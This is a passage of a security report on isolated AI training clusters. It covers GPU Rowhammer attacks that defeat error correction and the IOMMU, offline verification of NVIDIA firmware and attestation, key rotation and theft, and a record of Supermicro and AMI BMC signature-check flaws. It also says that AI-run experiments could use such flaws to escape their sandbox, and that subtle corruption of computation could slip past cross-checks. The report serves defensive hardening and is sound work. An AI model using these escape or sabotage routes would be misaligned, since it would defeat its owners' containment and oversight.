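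The newer attack defeats this defense. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) accessed the rows next to their target far more often than earlier attacks had. They caused at least 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on each of four workstation cards, whereas GPUBreach had caused 45 on the A6000. With so many flips, three sometimes fall in the same block, and the GPU may then "repair" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. The researchers found one such case on an A6000 with error correction on and used it to take over the server, again with the IOMMU on.

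| Card | Memory | Bit flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 |
| L4, L40 | GDDR6 | None found |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None found |
| A30 | HBM2 | None found |

The GPUs that train large models, such as the H100 and B300, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips next to the processor. The researchers tested only one card with HBM, the A30, and found no flips. That is reassuring, but a test of one older card doesn't show that newer ones are safe. Olgun and colleagues had already caused Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips in a 2023 laboratory study, without using a GPU. Error correction on data-centre GPUs can miss three wrong bits in a block, so it would not fully protect them if someone found a way to cause enough flips.

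The driver flaws do not depend on the type of memory. Lin and colleagues also tested the half of GPUBreach that exploits them on an L4, a server card, by simulating the bit flips, and it worked. No Rowhammer attack has been demonstrated on H100s, but their owners still can't rely on the IOMMU to protect the server from a GPU that an attacker already controls.

NVIDIA is more confident in the IOMMU. In its August 2026 notice, summarized by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, the company advises customers to use error correction and the IOMMU together, and to choose data-centre products where they need more assurance. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the server. That is true of GDDRHammer and GeForge, but both Toronto papers report full control of the server with the IOMMU on.

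No update can remove the weakness in the memory itself. The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026).

An isolated cluster may well run programs that nobody has reviewed. The SL5 draft lets AI models write and run their own experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Those experiments should not run on the four vulnerable cards, because an attack like GPUThor could let an experiment escape its environment.

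### What containment cannot stop

A GPU can corrupt a calculation without sending any data out. In another GPUBreach experiment, the researchers altered a single branch instruction in the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory. The accuracy of AI models that used the library fell from as much as 80% to zero. Neither a network barrier nor the IOMMU would have prevented this, because the change happened entirely within the GPU. A drop that large would be obvious, but a saboteur who reduced accuracy by one percentage point might go unnoticed for months.

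Containment also does little to protect the hardware from its own firmware. The BMC has to control the fans, and a power supply's firmware has to control the supply's output, so the owner cannot remove that access. The owner can install separate temperature sensors that cut the power if a server overheats. This would prevent some of the physical damage, but a saboteur could trigger the cut-off to stop a training run.

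A GPU can also become unusable without any physical damage. During the GPUThor tests, an A6000 with error correction enabled marked itself as defective within 18 hours, after a ninth uncorrectable error in one part of its memory. NVIDIA's rules would then have entitled the owner to a replacement.

Owners usually learn about a device's condition from the device itself. NVIDIA advises customers to watch the GPU's error counts for signs of Rowhammer, but Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. Errors that the GPU has "repaired" to a wrong value do not appear in the counts. These flaws are unintentional, but malicious firmware could report normal temperatures and no errors whatever was happening. It would still pass attestation if NVIDIA had signed it.

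### Checking results on other hardware

Supporters of containment reply that an owner can check one device's results against another's. The government catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on recommends using diverse technologies to protect against common-mode failures, in which one cause makes many components fail together. Two GPUs with the same malicious firmware could give the same wrong answer, but another company's accelerator would probably give a different one.

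Repeating all the work on a second kind of accelerator would roughly double the cost, but an owner can repeat a random sample instead. Suppose malicious firmware corrupts 1% of the steps in a training run. If the owner repeats 500 randomly chosen steps on the second kind of accelerator, the chance of missing every corrupted step is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Sampling is much less effective if the firmware corrupts only one step in a million.

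Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, can be checked with less computation, using a method the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s. Suppose a GPU multiplies matrices A and B and returns the result C. On another machine, the owner picks a random list of zeros and ones, r. That machine multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. The two answers always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, so checking with 20 random lists would miss an error less than once in a million attempts.

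For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, while each check takes 300 million. An ordinary processor running open-source code could therefore check a large share of a GPU's work. The GPU must not have access to r before it returns C, because with r it could produce a wrong result that passes the check.

Rounding limits both methods. AI accelerators calculate with low precision, and two chips that are working correctly get slightly different totals if they add the same numbers in a different order. The owner has to accept small differences, and a careful saboteur could keep each change within that margin. Whether many such changes could do serious harm to a model depends on how they add up over a long training run.

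Owners can cross-check a device's reports about itself in a similar way. A separate power meter on each rack shows whether the BMC's figures are plausible, and a technician can read the firmware directly from its memory chip and compare its hash with the published one. Neither check would uncover a hidden function in a genuine release, but each makes it harder to hide what a device is doing.

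## Whether a signed update can be verified with no connection to the maker

Even when closed code is tightly contained, the owner still has to bring new versions of it into the cluster. Before installing each update, the owner needs to confirm that it came from the maker and that nobody changed it on the way. After installing it, they need to confirm that the device is running the new version with the right settings.

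An owner can check an update's signature without a network, because the check needs only the file and a public key that the owner already trusts. To check which firmware a device is running, a verifier compares the device's attestation report with the maker's reference measurements, which the owner can also carry in. But the verifier normally also checks online whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates involved, and a saved copy of the revocation data soon goes out of date.

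### Checking packages before installation

Driver packages for Linux are the easiest to check. NVIDIA signs an index file for each of its package repositories. The index contains the hash of a list of packages, and the list contains the hash of each package. The owner copies these files onto a drive. Inside the cluster, Ubuntu's package manager, apt, checks the signature on the index with a stored NVIDIA key. It then checks the list against the hash in the index, and the driver package against the hash in the list.

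Firmware is harder to check in advance because the device holds the key that determines which files it accepts. The owner can still confirm that the file did not change between the download and the server by signing its hash on the connected side and checking it inside the cluster. If the file was already wrong when downloaded, the device should reject it, assuming its checking code has no bugs.

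Official instructions do not always include a step for verifying an update. NVIDIA's *Importing Artifacts into the Air-Gapped Environment* covers Mission Control, the company's software for running large clusters. An administrator copies a bundle to the server that manages the others and runs a script with full privileges. The script loads container images into a private registry, copies packages and installs a plug-in, and the administrator then installs several diagnostic tools by hand. The procedure never checks the bundle's hash or signature, and it installs some packages with dpkg, which does not check signatures by default.

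In one step, the administrator installs a diagnostic package and then copies a signing key from it into the folder where Ubuntu keeps keys for package sources. An intruder who replaced the package could also have replaced the key. To detect this, the owner can check the whole bundle against a signed hash before running the script, and compare the key with a copy obtained separately.

Smaller systems have been harder to update offline. A customer asked how to update a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer, without an internet connection. NVIDIA's support staff replied that setup and upgrades required a connection, but that they were working on a solution. NVIDIA has since added installation from a USB drive or a local server, with an optional on-site copy of its package repository.

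### Why the "local" verifier needs a connection

NVIDIA offers a remote verifier, which runs on its own servers, and a local one, which runs on the customer's. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier collects the GPU's report and compares the values on site, but it still uses NVIDIA's measurement and revocation services.

NVIDIA's other descriptions of local attestation could mislead a buyer. *Integration Options* recommends it for air-gapped environments and states that it has "Zero network dependencies after initial setup", but a comparison table under the same title rates its network dependency as medium. The table is more accurate. A user with H200 GPUs on an air-gapped network reported that local attestation failed because the revocation request timed out.

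Other companies' verifiers can also depend on the maker's service. Intel runs a cloud service that can check an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together. It forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its measurement service argues that hosting the files centrally keeps them away from customers' systems, which an intruder may have compromised. This is a weak reason to require a connection, because NVIDIA signs the files and altering one would invalidate its signature. But an intruder could delete a stored file or replace it with an older one, so the owner should keep the files on a separate server.

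### Using stored measurement files

The owner can download the measurement files in advance. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows how to request the driver and VBIOS files by version number. Each file includes its certificate chain, which the owner checks against a stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would require an account key for these services and would slow down requests without one. Only the connected machine that downloads the files therefore needs an account.

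NVIDIA's current tools accept the stored files, and the *Configuration Guide* for its attestation software development kit (SDK) shows how to read them from a folder. However, the guide's complete example creates the folder store but never passes it to the verifier. If an administrator copied that example, the verifier would probably still try to reach NVIDIA. A lower-level example in NVIDIA's *User Guide* does pass the store to the verifier, so it is the better one to copy.

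An older Python tool also works with stored files. NVIDIA's *Usage* page lists options for the locations of the driver file, the VBIOS file and the root certificate.

### How long a revocation answer lasts

To check a certificate, the verifier sends the certificate's serial number and hashes that identify its issuer to NVIDIA's revocation service. The service returns a signed response that marks the certificate as good, revoked or unknown. NVIDIA's certificates can also have a temporary status called "hold", and the Python tool has an option to continue despite a hold.

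NVIDIA also revokes certificates for reasons other than stolen keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that if the company revokes the certificate for a measurement file, the driver or VBIOS version is no longer usable and customers must switch to another. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's own certificate, the guide recommends replacing the device or software. An isolated cluster that skips revocation checks would miss both warnings.

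Anyone can save a signed response to a file, but the sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, produced on September 11, 2024, was valid for only 24 hours. If carrying files into a cluster takes five days, such a response expires four days before it arrives. The sample command also includes an option that turns off verification of the response, so an owner who copies the command has to check the signature separately.

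The SDK's standard revocation client accepts a web address and has no setting for a saved response, but the owner can point it to a small server inside the cluster that returns saved responses. As a safeguard, a verifier can include a new random number, or nonce, in each request and check for it in the response, which rules out responses saved earlier. The Python tool can turn this nonce off, but the response still expires after a day. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documentation specifies that the SDK never keeps a cached response beyond its expiry time.

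NVIDIA publishes the SDK's source code, so an owner could modify it to accept older responses. The owner would then have to decide the maximum age to accept and maintain the change through later releases.

A simpler option is to check for revoked certificates from outside the cluster. Before a server enters the cluster, the owner saves a copy of the certificates NVIDIA issued for each GPU. A connected machine can then check them every day, along with the certificates for the measurement files. If NVIDIA revokes one, staff carry a warning into the cluster. No data has to leave the cluster, although NVIDIA learns which certificates the owner checks.

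The owner can also take the evidence to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* describes a tool that saves a GPU's attestation evidence to a file, which another computer can verify later if it also has the nonce used to collect the evidence. This gives a current answer, but data must leave the cluster and NVIDIA receives the GPU's unique identity. The method could work for an occasional audit, but it would be impractical every time a GPU in confidential mode restarts.

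AMD's system for its server processors suits isolated sites better, because AMD publishes one signed list of revoked certificates for each product line, which covers every processor in that line. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, by the security company Anjuna, explains how Anjuna's software stores these lists. The software rejects a list that was not signed with AMD's root key, is older than the stored list, or has passed its expiry date. Attestation fails without a current list. By default the software discards a stored list after 24 hours, but the owner can turn this limit off and rely on AMD's expiry date.

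### Trust Outpost

NVIDIA's product for this problem is Trust Outpost, a server that stores measurement and revocation data on the customer's premises, where verifiers in the cluster send their requests instead of to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, among others, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, customers with the right subscription can download it as a container, with installation files and a bundle of source code.

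NVIDIA rates Trust Outpost's network dependency as low but does not explain in its description how the cache receives new revocation responses at a site with no connection. If those responses also last 24 hours, somebody has to deliver new ones every day. Before signing the agreement, an owner should ask how long the responses last, how to import them and what happens when they expire.

Owners should also check their licence. Customers without an enterprise licence may use NVIDIA's attestation services and software only to develop a confidential computing service.

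### Reference measurements for network cards

NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for its network cards in a newer format, CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists CoRIM files for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX files with the firmware, so an administrator can collect both at once.

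The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a wiki page that describes the contents of one of these files, for firmware version 28.39.4082 on a ConnectX-7 card. The file contains five measurements. Four are SHA-512 hashes, and the fifth is a four-byte value that NVIDIA does not document for this card. If it means the same thing as on BlueField-3, it is the version number of the firmware's configuration.

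The CoRIM file does not contain the certificate needed to check its signature, only the certificate's web address and hash. An owner of an isolated cluster therefore also needs to download the certificate and the rest of its chain and carry them in with the file. NVIDIA publishes the chain on a separate website, along with root certificates for ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 devices.

The signing certificate is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, so it is unlikely to expire during the card's working life. The certificate includes addresses for both the online service and a downloadable revocation list, which an owner could import much as Anjuna's customers import AMD's.

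NVIDIA's files follow an early draft of the CoRIM format. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the open-source tool cocli could read them only in a special compatibility version as of July 2025. An administrator should test the tool on the connected side before using it inside the cluster.

### Four updates for one server

Suppose an owner wants to update the driver, GPU firmware, NIC firmware and BMC firmware of an H100 server with ConnectX-7 cards. When the cluster was built, the owner compared NVIDIA's package key and root certificates each with a copy from a second source, then stored them inside the cluster. The owner also created their own signing key. Its public half is in the cluster, and its private half is on a hardware token that two employees must use together.

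An administrator on the connected side downloads the four updates, the two GPU measurement files, the CoRIM file and all the certificates. A colleague downloads everything again on another computer, over a different internet connection, and compares the hashes. The comparison would reveal tampering on one computer or connection, but not tampering at NVIDIA.

They then install the updates on a spare server of the same model outside the cluster and attest its GPUs through NVIDIA's live services. This shows that the new versions work and match the measurement files, and that NVIDIA has not revoked them. Finally, the two employees write and sign a manifest listing every file with its hash, version and download date.

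A computer at the cluster's checkpoint verifies the manifest's signature and recomputes each hash. The administrator installs the updates on one server, restarts it and runs the second set of checks before updating the others.

| Update | Where the trusted key came from | Checked on the connected side | Checked inside | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | NVIDIA's package key, stored when the cluster was built | Signature on the package index; live attestation | Manifest; apt's signature and hash checks; attestation with the stored driver file | Package hash, version, key fingerprint |
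| GPU firmware | Keys in the GPU and its root of trust; root certificate for the measurement file | Second download; live attestation | Manifest; device's signature check; attestation with the stored VBIOS file | Old and new VBIOS versions, certificate expiry dates |
| NIC firmware | Key in the card; root certificate for the CoRIM file | Second download; CoRIM signature | Manifest; card's signature check; card's measurements against the CoRIM file | Card model, version, signing certificate |
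| BMC firmware | Key in the server's root of trust | Second download; trial on the spare server | Manifest; root of trust's check; version number; memory chip read directly on a few servers | Package hash, version, who read the chip and when |

The evidence is weaker for components lower in the table. The owner checks the driver with a key they hold, and attestation then covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver's kernel module needs its own signature check. NVIDIA's command-line tool attests only GPUs and the NVSwitch chips that connect them, so the owner needs other software to request measurements from the network card. The IETF describes NVIDIA's measurement service as covering GPUs and network products, which leaves out the BMC. For the BMC, the owner relies mostly on the server's root of trust and on the version number the BMC itself reports.

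A good record lets somebody reconstruct the decision later. NVIDIA's attestation results include each certificate's expiry date and whether the revocation response was valid and contained the right nonce. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has fields for BIOS, BMC and GPU firmware versions, with a column for who supplied the evidence. The owner should also record when the revocation data left NVIDIA, because recording only the date of the check inside the cluster makes old data look newer than it is.

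### How long a revoked key stays trusted

Suppose an owner downloads revocation lists every 30 days and each takes 5 days to enter the cluster. If NVIDIA revokes a key just after the download on day 0, the revocation is in the list downloaded on day 30, which arrives on day 35. The cluster accepts the key until then. The longest delay is the time between downloads plus the transfer time, or 35 days here. The average delay is half the time between downloads plus the transfer time, or 20 days.

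| Time between downloads | Transfer time | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 35 days | 20 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 8 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 30 hours | 18 hours |

These delays start when the maker revokes the key. A thief may have used the key for weeks before anyone noticed, and during that time even customers with a connection could have accepted updates signed with it.

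On the 30-day schedule, each list must also stay valid for at least 35 days from its download, or it will expire before the next one arrives. If responses last 24 hours and take 6 hours to transfer, even daily downloads leave the cluster without a valid response for 6 hours each day. Downloading a new response every 18 hours would just close the gap, which is feasible over an automated one-way link but barely feasible with drives carried by hand.

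Most owners will do better with a monthly routine and an emergency procedure. Someone on the connected side checks for revocations and security notices every day. If one is serious, they don't wait for the next import to send a signed instruction blocking the affected key or version. If an emergency transfer takes one day, the longest delay falls from 35 days to about two.

### Old versions and wrong clocks

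An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall it. The old release would also pass attestation if the verifier had the matching measurement file and NVIDIA had not revoked that file's certificate.

The strongest protection against downgrades is a device that stores a minimum version number in fuses or protected memory and rejects anything older. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that once customers install version 1.8.0 or later of its firmware for Hopper server boards, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This may not mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade, so owners should test it on a spare server.

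This protection prevents the owner of an isolated cluster from reinstalling the old release if a new one turns out to be faulty. The owner has to wait for NVIDIA to fix the problem and for the fix to pass the checkpoint, which is a good reason to update one server first.

Owners can add their own limits in the verifier. If they remove the measurement files for old versions from the folder, a GPU running one of those versions fails verification because its measurements have no match. NVIDIA's command-line tool also accepts a file of extra rules. The sample rule requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, and an owner could add a minimum driver version. An intruder could still install an old version, but the verifier would detect it.

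Expiry dates protect the cluster only if its clocks are right. Someone who set a verifier's clock back to September 11, 2024 could make NVIDIA's sample response look current without forging anything, even if NVIDIA had since revoked the certificate. Anjuna's refusal to replace a list with an older one doesn't depend on the clock, so it would still work. Similarly, an owner can stop the verifier from running if its clock shows a date earlier than that of the last import.

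Clocks also fail by accident. A server with a dead clock battery may start up with its date set many years in the past and reject valid certificates because their start dates appear to be in the future. An isolated cluster therefore needs its own time server, which staff can compare with an outside clock at each import. The processors that check firmware at start-up usually have no reliable clock and ignore expiry dates, so a server with the wrong date should still start.

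Even if the clock is correct and the owner changes nothing, attestation can fail because a certificate has expired. NVIDIA advises customers to install a newer version if the certificate for a measurement file expires, and to replace the device if the device's own certificate expires. Recording the expiry dates at each import gives the owner time to prepare.

### When NVIDIA changes a key

On April 27, 2022, NVIDIA began replacing the keys that sign its CUDA package repositories for Linux. For Ubuntu and Debian, the new key ends in 3bf863cc and the old one in 7fa2af80. Computers that had only the old key could no longer verify NVIDIA's package index, and apt reported that a public key was missing. Users had to install the new key by hand or through a small package called cuda-keyring, and NVIDIA told them to delete the old one.

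This was an annoyance on a connected computer. In an isolated cluster, the first import after the change would fail at the checkpoint, and an administrator under pressure might accept whatever key came with the files, which would defeat the check.

A safer way is for the maker to sign the new key with the old one, so that a cluster that trusts the old key can verify the new one. If the maker has not done this, or is retiring the old key because someone stole it, the owner has to check the new key's fingerprint against several sources, such as the maker's website, a known contact reached by phone and a copy that another customer downloaded. The owner then signs the new key with their own and carries it into the cluster before the first package that needs it. They remove the old key once no approved package depends on it.

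GitHub, which offers signed records of how programs were built, recommends downloading a new set of trusted keys with every import into an offline environment. This makes a key change less likely to come as a surprise. But the owner should approve the new keys before the cluster trusts them, rather than treat them as just another file in the bundle.

### When somebody steals a key

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and published some of the stolen data, including two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Within days, security researchers found malicious programs that carried NVIDIA's signature, among them tools for controlling computers remotely and stealing passwords.

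Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for older certificates to keep existing drivers working. Administrators could set their own rules for which NVIDIA drivers Windows would load, but had to take care not to block the genuine ones.

The stolen keys signed Windows programs, so they would not have let anyone install firmware on an H100 or add packages to NVIDIA's Linux repositories. But the theft shows that an intruder can steal signing keys from NVIDIA. If a thief had taken the current Linux package key, an isolated cluster on the 30-day schedule could have trusted false packages for up to 35 days after NVIDIA announced the theft. The owner's signed manifest would help, because the thief would also have to get a false package past the two employees who approve each file.

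The keys behind the revocation service need protection too. In NVIDIA's sample, the certificate of the server that signed the response was valid for three years, until October 31, 2026, and was marked as exempt from revocation checks. Anyone who stole that server's private key could have marked revoked certificates from the same issuer as good until that date, and even a verifier connected to NVIDIA would have had no standard way to notice.

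A stolen firmware key would be even harder to handle, because the code that verifies firmware at start-up is in permanent memory and does not check revocation lists. Some chips have room for several keys and can permanently disable one of them, but the command to do so usually arrives in a signed update. Each server in an isolated cluster would keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key until someone brought in that update and installed it.

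## Whether signature checks hold: the record of server management controllers

A signing key protects a device only if the device checks signatures correctly, however well the maker guards the key. Much of the public evidence on how these checks fail comes from baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro, a large server maker, needed three attempts to fix one kind of mistake in how its BMCs check new firmware.

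### Why the BMC is the hardest case

A BMC can replace a server's other firmware, and it keeps running while the server is off. Security software on the server can't see what the BMC is doing. *Lights Out*, Moore's review of BMC research, points out that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the BMC's firmware untouched, because that firmware is on a separate flash chip. Moore, who founded the security company runZero, presented the review at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

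An intruder who controls a BMC can also fake a firmware upgrade. In 2021, researchers found malicious firmware, which they named iLOBleed, that had been in the BMCs of HPE servers since about 2020. It could wipe a server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. The version number that a BMC reports is therefore weak evidence of what it is running.

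American Megatrends (AMI) is often the outside company that supplies a server maker's BMC code. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies that have used AMI's MegaRAC firmware. One mistake by AMI can therefore affect servers from competing brands. AMI's fix then has to go through each server maker before an owner can download it and carry it into an isolated cluster.

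### A list inside the file

An administrator updates a Supermicro BMC by uploading an image, a single file containing the bootloader, the operating system and the BMC's other software. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the BMC checks the image. The BMC reads a public key from its own flash chip and the signature from the new image. It uses a table in the image to find the signed regions and computes one hash over all of them. It then uses the key to check the signature against the hash, and installs the image if they match.

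The BMC mistakenly used an image's table to decide what to check before verifying that the table was genuine. Whoever prepares an image also writes its table, so they could influence what the BMC checked without breaking the cryptography, which is strong.

A Supermicro BMC could find all the signed contents in an altered firmware image and then run something else. As an analogy, suppose a clerk checks the signature on a ten-page contract against whichever pages the cover sheet lists. A forger could replace page 3, move the original page 3 to the back and change the cover sheet to match. The clerk would find all ten signed pages, but anyone who read the contract in order would read the forged page.

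A checker can avoid this by having the list built in, or by requiring the signature to cover the list it uses. Supermicro has several versions of the check on different boards. According to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), the X12STL-F board had the list built in, which prevented this attack. But Supermicro had not enabled the root of trust on that board, although the BMC chip supported it, so someone with physical access could write any firmware directly to the flash chip.

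### Three rounds of fixes

Alexander Tereshkin, of NVIDIA's security research team, was the first to find the flaw now known as CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2025 credited Tereshkin and described the flaw as one in the "firmware image authentication design". Tereshkin also found two errors in the code that reads an uploaded image. A malformed file could overflow the BMC's memory and take control of the BMC while it was still checking the file. Binarly, a security company, scanned its collection of Supermicro firmware and found hundreds of affected products.

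Supermicro's first fix limited where the regions in the table could be and which of them could count as signed. But the BMC still took the table from the uploaded file, and Binarly got an altered image past the new checks. Supermicro disclosed the bypass in September 2025 as CVE-2025-7937.

Binarly found the same mistake on another board, the X13SEM-F, which Supermicro sold as having a root of trust. This board ran the check in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system, but the check still relied on a table in the image. Binarly installed an image with an altered operating system kernel, and the BMC ran it. The root of trust did not stop this because it checked only the bootloader at start-up. The kernel was checked only during the update, and Binarly had already bypassed that check. This flaw is CVE-2025-6198.

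Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for September 2025 rates both flaws as high severity and lists the boards that need new firmware. One is the H13DSG-OM, a board for AMD's MI300X accelerators, so the flaws affected AI servers.

The second fix required the table to be in a fixed place, but the BMC still did not confirm that the signature covered the table it had used. On one board, the update also removed the checks Supermicro had added in the first fix. Binarly bypassed the new checks on both boards. Binarly reported the X13SEM-F flaw on October 16, 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Supermicro released fixes for the two new flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, in January 2026.

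This time the repair appears to work. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined the new firmware for two boards and concluded that it blocks every attack that depends on rearranging the image. The BMC now accepts regions only at locations fixed in its own code, and any change to the table also changes the hash.

The new rules also prevent downgrades, because older images for the two boards have regions in places that the BMC no longer allows. Before the final fix, an X13SEM-F would accept older signed firmware, including versions with the original flaw. Supermicro lists anti-rollback among its servers' security features, but notes that some features may not apply to every product.

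Ivanov points out two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro still signs with the same key, so the flawed versions have valid signatures and only the layout rules keep them out. On the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment. It should stop a tampered file, but an intruder who already has full control of the BMC could probably bypass it.

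Binarly sells firmware analysis and advertises it in the same articles, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told SecurityWeek that the findings show "how fragile firmware validation can be" (*Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*). The technical claims are still well supported, because Supermicro confirmed each flaw and Binarly published its test images for others to check.

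There is much less evidence of real attacks. Supermicro said in both of its 2025 bulletins that it knew of no malicious use. CISA's entry in the official record of CVE-2025-12006, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, also lists no exploitation as of January 2026. Still, throughout 2025, the signature check on an affected board could fail even if the owner installed every update promptly.

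### Test keys in production firmware

A correct check is also useless if the device accepts the wrong key. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* reported in 2024 that a Supermicro server's BMC accepted a key whose certificate was named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Binarly found the same key in the firmware of 25 other server series.

Developers use test keys to try out firmware before release, and often guard them less carefully than production keys. The BMC's start-up code tries several keys in turn and continues if any matches the signature. Anyone with the private half of the test key could therefore sign code that the BMC would start. Binarly had not seen the private half in circulation. It also had no device to test, so it could only infer which keys Supermicro had stored in the chip's permanent memory.

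Supermicro declined the report in July 2024. According to Ivanov, Supermicro replied that other code also authenticates the image with production keys. That defense is reasonable if the other code works, but CVE-2025-6198 later showed that that code could fail. In September 2025, Ivanov wrote that the latest firmware for the X13SEM-F still accepted the test key.

In July 2024, the same month it declined Binarly's report, Supermicro announced a fix for a similar problem in its BIOS. Its *Security Center* explains that some products used a platform key, the top key for Secure Boot, that AMI had generated and supplied only as an example. Before buying servers, an owner can ask the maker to confirm in writing which keys each device accepts.

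### Attacks that avoid the signature check

A BMC checks signatures when it installs or starts code. If the genuine code contains a flaw, an attacker can use it to take control of the running code without altering any signed file. NVIDIA's study of AMI's BMC firmware, which Moore dates to 2023, found several ways to do this. The researchers had no source code and worked from firmware copied from a device.

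The most serious flaw was in the login code, which copied whatever the user sent into a fixed-size area of memory without checking the length. NVIDIA's researchers used this to run their own code before logging in. This was not difficult, because the firmware lacked standard protections such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. The BMC also encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys next to them.

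The researchers then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings and get full access to its operating system without a password. They also found that the BMC could write to the chip that holds the server's system firmware, and used this to turn off Secure Boot, one of the dangers identified in the NSA's guidance.

AMI repaired the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers. NVIDIA published its own notices at the same time so that owners of affected NVIDIA systems would not have to wait for AMI's.

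Attackers have used another flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085. One false header in a request made the BMC skip the password check, so they needed only a network connection to its web interface. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* lists HPE, Asus and ASRockRack as makers of products confirmed to be affected. The HPE model is the Cray XD670, a server for eight NVIDIA GPUs.

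CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. According to Eclypsium, the company that discovered the flaw, CISA lists a vulnerability only after verifying reports of real attacks. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* reported that some server makers had released patches by the time CISA listed the flaw.

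### The longer record

Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers and used several AI models to help analyze them. The team confirmed 123 findings and rated 9 of them critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login to exploit, but the team found four chains of flaws, across three makers' systems, that work without one.

Some makers' signature checks were weaker than Supermicro's. One BMC read its public key from a file that an attacker could replace. For another maker's images, the team found only a checksum, a short number used to detect accidental damage, which anyone can recompute after changing the file.

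A third maker's BMC accepted unsigned configuration backups and ignored the result of the checksum it computed for each one. An altered backup could plant a program that ran with full rights at every start, and a reset did not remove it. The firmware stayed unchanged, so even a perfect signature check on updates would not have detected the program.

Moore's results also give some support to relying on signatures, since even a flawed signature check can slow an attacker. The team often got full control of a BMC's operating system, but Moore describes the next step, permanently changing the firmware, as "tough".

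Signature checks have failed in main processors too. A March 2025 Supermicro security notice describes a weakness Google found in how AMD processors verify microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. The weakness let an administrator load microcode that AMD had not approved. Gu and colleagues reported no comparable flaw in the H100, but they studied how data moves to and from the GPU and did not try to defeat its firmware checks.

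More BMC flaws have come out since Moore's talk. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC, the open-source BMC software, that let attackers bypass its login or gain higher privileges. Moore lists NVIDIA, Supermicro and Dell among OpenBMC's users, so each may need to issue its own update. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, also lists HPE, Dell and AMI among the affected makers. runZero plans to publish more details as the disclosure process for each flaw ends.

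### Which attacks isolation removes

Cutting the outside connection keeps attackers on the internet from exploiting AMI's login flaw and the flaws NVIDIA found. An attacker on any machine inside the cluster that can reach the BMC can still exploit them, so owners need to install the fixes and keep BMCs on a separate network.

Moore's measurements suggest that owners take less care with BMCs that outsiders can't reach. The team scanned about 125,000 management devices on the public internet and 130,000 on companies' internal networks. Nearly all of the internal devices were BMCs. Before the new findings, an attacker could take over 2.0% of the internet devices and 8.3% of the internal ones without a password. With the new findings, the figures rose to 22.9% and 29.2%.

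47% of the internal devices would also send a hash of an account's password to anyone who asked, which an attacker can use to test guesses on another computer. The old management protocol IPMI requires this, so the remedy is to turn IPMI off. The figure comes from corporate networks, not isolated AI clusters, but operators of both are tempted to neglect hidden equipment.

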